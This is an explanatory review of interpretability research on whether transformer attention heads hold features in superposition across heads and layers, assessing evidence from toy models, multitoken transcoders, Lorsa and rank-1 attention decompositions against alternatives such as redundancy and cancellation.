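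The model had to produce this target with two heads. It learned a 2 by 5 matrix whose columns m_1, …, m_5 give each feature's share in each head, and it used these shares to mix both the patterns and the OV matrices. If the rows of R are the tokens' residual vectors, multiplying out gives an output before the ReLU of

Σ_ij (m_i·m_j) A_i R O_j^T.

The terms with i = j are the five wanted features. Every other term is interference, because it moves information according to one feature's pattern and writes it with another feature's OV matrix. This interference disappears only if m_i and m_j are perpendicular, so two heads can hold at most two features without interference. The trained model still mixed the five features into its two heads, in a regular arrangement much like those in the autoencoder.

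Superposition tended to disappear when the OV matrices were dense. If this carries over to language models, heads that copy many features at once, such as induction heads, should be less prone to superposition than heads that move one specific fact.

This is the clearest toy example of superposition across heads, but it leaves out the QK side. The model receives attention patterns as input and can mix them with negative weights. A real head has to compute its pattern from scores of limited rank, and softmax never gives negative attention. Luger and colleagues doubt whether any of the past toy models, including Anthropic's own, capture something that occurs in real heads.

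### Multitoken transcoders

The main evidence from language models comes from replacement models, which are networks trained to imitate a layer using parts that are easier to interpret than the layer's own. Jermyn and colleagues used a replacement model called a multitoken transcoder, which works in three steps.

1. An encoder reads each token's residual vector and computes a strength for every feature in a large dictionary.
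2. Each feature has a fixed list of weights, one per head, called its head loading vector. These weights combine the original layer's attention patterns into one pattern for that feature, which moves the feature's strength between tokens.
3. A decoder turns the strengths that arrive at each token into an output vector.

One study trained transcoders with 100,000 features on single layers of an 18-layer transformer. Many features had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as the few 2's in a long list of 1's. Induction features relied mainly on known induction heads. Features with similar loadings often had related functions, such as predicting delimiters or finding the current token's place in a sentence.

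To measure how much the heads share, Jermyn and colleagues trained another version in which each feature could use only one head. At equal error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features as the original. Its features also attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated. They called this a "moderate update" towards superposition.

A moderate assessment seems right, because redundancy could produce the same gap. Suppose three heads attend to the same token and each copies part of the same feature along a slightly different direction. An unrestricted transcoder can describe this with one feature, while the single-head version needs three. That three-to-one ratio is within the reported range, but it doesn't require the heads to hold more features than there are heads.

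To look for sharing across layers, Jermyn and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on the heads' value vectors, one for layer 4, one for layer 10, and one for both layers together. They chose layers 4 and 10 because those contained the clearest induction heads. At equal error, the joint autoencoder needed roughly half as many active features as the two separate ones combined. Jermyn and colleagues consider this significant evidence of representations that extend across layers.

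If a joint dictionary for two layers needs half as many entries as two separate dictionaries, that is weaker evidence of a shared computation than of shared features. A value vector depends only on its own token's residual vector, before any attention takes place. If a feature enters the residual stream early and is still there at layer 10, the values in both layers can contain it. One joint entry then replaces two separate ones, and this overlap alone would halve the count. Choosing two layers with the same kind of head makes such overlap more likely.

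Attention outputs are more informative, because they also depend on where the heads attend. Jermyn and colleagues found that a cross-layer autoencoder for attention outputs, combined with transcoders for the MLPs, gave a somewhat better trade-off between error and sparsity than separate autoencoders for each layer. Together, all the results made them more confident that superposition occurs across both heads and layers.

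### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

A multitoken transcoder reuses the original attention patterns, so it cannot show how those patterns arise. Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, learns its own. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* introduced it in 2025 as a replacement for a whole attention layer. It consists of thousands of units, each of which reads along one direction w_v and writes along one direction w_o. If A_j is a unit's attention to token j, its activation is

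z = Σ_j A_j (w_v·s_j),

and its output is z w_o. At each token, only the units with the largest activations contribute to the layer's output. Training minimizes the squared difference from the original layer's output.

| Model | Original heads per layer | Lorsa units per layer | Separate sets of QK weights | Active units per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 96 | 64 |
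| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 256 | 128 |

Despite its name, Lorsa is low-rank only on the OV side. Its units keep the full query and key dimension of the original heads because reducing it made the fit much worse. To save parameters, the units share query and key weights in groups of 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama. Each group therefore resembles an ordinary head with sparse output directions, and explaining why it attends to a particular position is as difficult as it is for an ordinary head.

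The paper's case for superposition starts with heads that perform unrelated functions. For example, one "successor head" turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" but also handles acronyms. The paper also cites an earlier attempt to interpret every head in GPT-2, which failed for more than 90% of them. Neither observation is strong evidence for superposition, since unrelated functions can use separate output directions, and a head may be hard to interpret because its one function needs many dimensions.

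To measure how many heads each Lorsa unit in Pythia-160M draws on, the researchers wrote the unit's output as a combination of the original heads' outputs and counted the heads needed to account for 90% of it. About half the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and the remaining eighth needed more. The researchers state in the paper's main text that about 25% of units are spread over multiple heads, which matches these figures only if "multiple" means three or more.

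The counts are approximate for other reasons. A unit that gets 85% of its output from one head and 15% from another counts as needing two heads. And if two heads write nearly the same thing, many splits between them fit almost equally well, so the method is least reliable where heads are redundant.

One unit handles induction for the word "you" and draws almost equally on two heads in layer 5 of Pythia-160M. A separate causal test identified both as induction heads. The two heads seem more likely to be doing the same kind of work than to each contain a hidden function. If so, this does not conflict with the January 2024 toy model, in which dense copying discouraged superposition.

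Another result suggests that the original heads are reasonable units, because Lorsa can imitate a layer nearly as well when each of its units is tied to a single head. When the researchers fixed Lorsa's query and key weights at the original heads' values, so that every unit used the attention pattern of one original head, 12.4% of the variance in the layer's output remained unexplained, compared with 11.3% when Lorsa learned these weights from a random start. This is compatible with the transcoder result, since a small difference in error can correspond to a large difference in the number of active features.

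Lorsa's units also share computations. In Llama, the 36 in the prompt "36+62=" activates three of them. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. A smaller unit therefore does not necessarily explain a computation by itself.

Lorsa also treats each layer separately, so it would miss a computation that several layers share. Later work has mostly used Lorsa as a tool. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes how Lorsa's developers combined it with transcoders for the MLP layers, which lets users trace computations through both attention and MLP layers in Qwen3-1.7B.

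### One attention rule in several heads

Bushnaq and colleagues take each rank-1 piece from the query or key weights of a whole layer rather than a single head, so one query piece can contribute to the queries of every head. Their model has six heads per layer, and in the layer they studied most closely, most query and key pieces had some weight in all six.

A piece's weight in several heads is only indirect evidence that those heads share a computation. Removing the piece is a more direct test. One head in this layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several others also attend to recent tokens. In several heads, the query piece mentioned earlier, which matters on nearly every token, and its key piece for recent tokens interact most strongly at short distances. Removing this query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to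 them strongly, while removing any other query piece had no visible effect.

Someone who decomposed just one of these heads could find the rule "attend to recent tokens", but would not learn that other heads follow it too. The heads seem to use this shared rule to copy different information. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that the heads' OV matrices read from the residual stream, and found about as much overlap as between random matrices, or slightly less. One head can copy at most H = 128 dimensions of this model's 768-dimensional residual stream, so five heads that attended identically could copy up to 640.

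Other rules are concentrated in fewer heads. One query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It pairs with two key pieces, one for "it" and another for "there", "here" and "it", to detect phrases such as "it is" and "there is". The query piece lies mainly in one head, with a smaller part in a second and almost nothing in the other four.

Bushnaq and colleagues do not describe these cases as superposition. They reserve "attention head superposition" for a layer that spreads a set of computations across a smaller number of heads. Their pieces also describe the model imperfectly. When they kept only the pieces that mattered on each input, the model performed about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training.

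### Other explanations for spreading

We can find that a feature draws on several heads without knowing why it does. The table compares some simple arrangements of two heads that all produce the same output, m. As in the opening example, p comes from an irrelevant token.

| Arrangement | Head A writes | Head B writes | Layer's output | Output without head B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head does everything | m | nothing | m | m |
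| Redundancy | 0.5m | 0.5m | m | 0.5m |
| Cancellation | m + p | −p | m | m + p |

Removing a head can distinguish redundant heads from heads that cancel each other's output. The correct output gets weaker if the heads are redundant, while an output that the full layer did not produce appears if they cancel. Superposition would also involve some cancellation, but the same few heads would have to serve more features than there are heads, and removing one would disturb several unrelated features. This last condition is necessary because heads can cancel without superposition, as in the two-head solution to the skip-trigram task, where they cancel perfectly while carrying out a single conditional.

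Heads may need to share feature pairs because, as *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* argues, distributing the pairs among heads reduces interference. But some of this sharing may be unnecessary. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gave the language models GPT-2 and OLMo further training that encouraged sparse attention. Explaining 90% of a model's behaviour on a copying task then took substantially fewer heads than before. The original models therefore probably used more heads for copying than the architecture required. Retraining can also change how a model does the task, so this result does not show which of the original heads were redundant.

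The replacement model may itself be biased toward spreading computations across heads. Multitoken transcoders and Lorsa limit the number of active features, not the number of original heads behind each one. A feature that combines five heads counts the same toward that limit as a feature from one head, so training will tend to merge heads whose outputs usually occur together, whether or not they perform a single computation. The pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues learned have a similar bias, because a piece that serves six heads counts once. Imitating the original model well with sparse features is therefore not enough to establish superposition. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) likewise notes that the success of sparse dictionaries in general is not a direct test of the superposition hypothesis.

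These alternatives help explain why Luger and colleagues still lacked a confirmed example a year after the transcoder results. They would accept as an example a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when a few heads are viewed together. They would also accept a feature hidden in the weak activations of many heads that each look interpretable when strongly active. The line-breaking heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do not qualify, because each makes sense on its own. By that standard, neither the "you" unit nor the shared attention to recent tokens would qualify.

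Luger and colleagues would like to see the existing methods applied to a few early-layer heads that researchers already understand. This would also test the methods' own tendency to spread a computation across heads. If a replacement model mixed several heads into one feature even where each head was known to work alone, its results on less familiar heads would be weak evidence about superposition.
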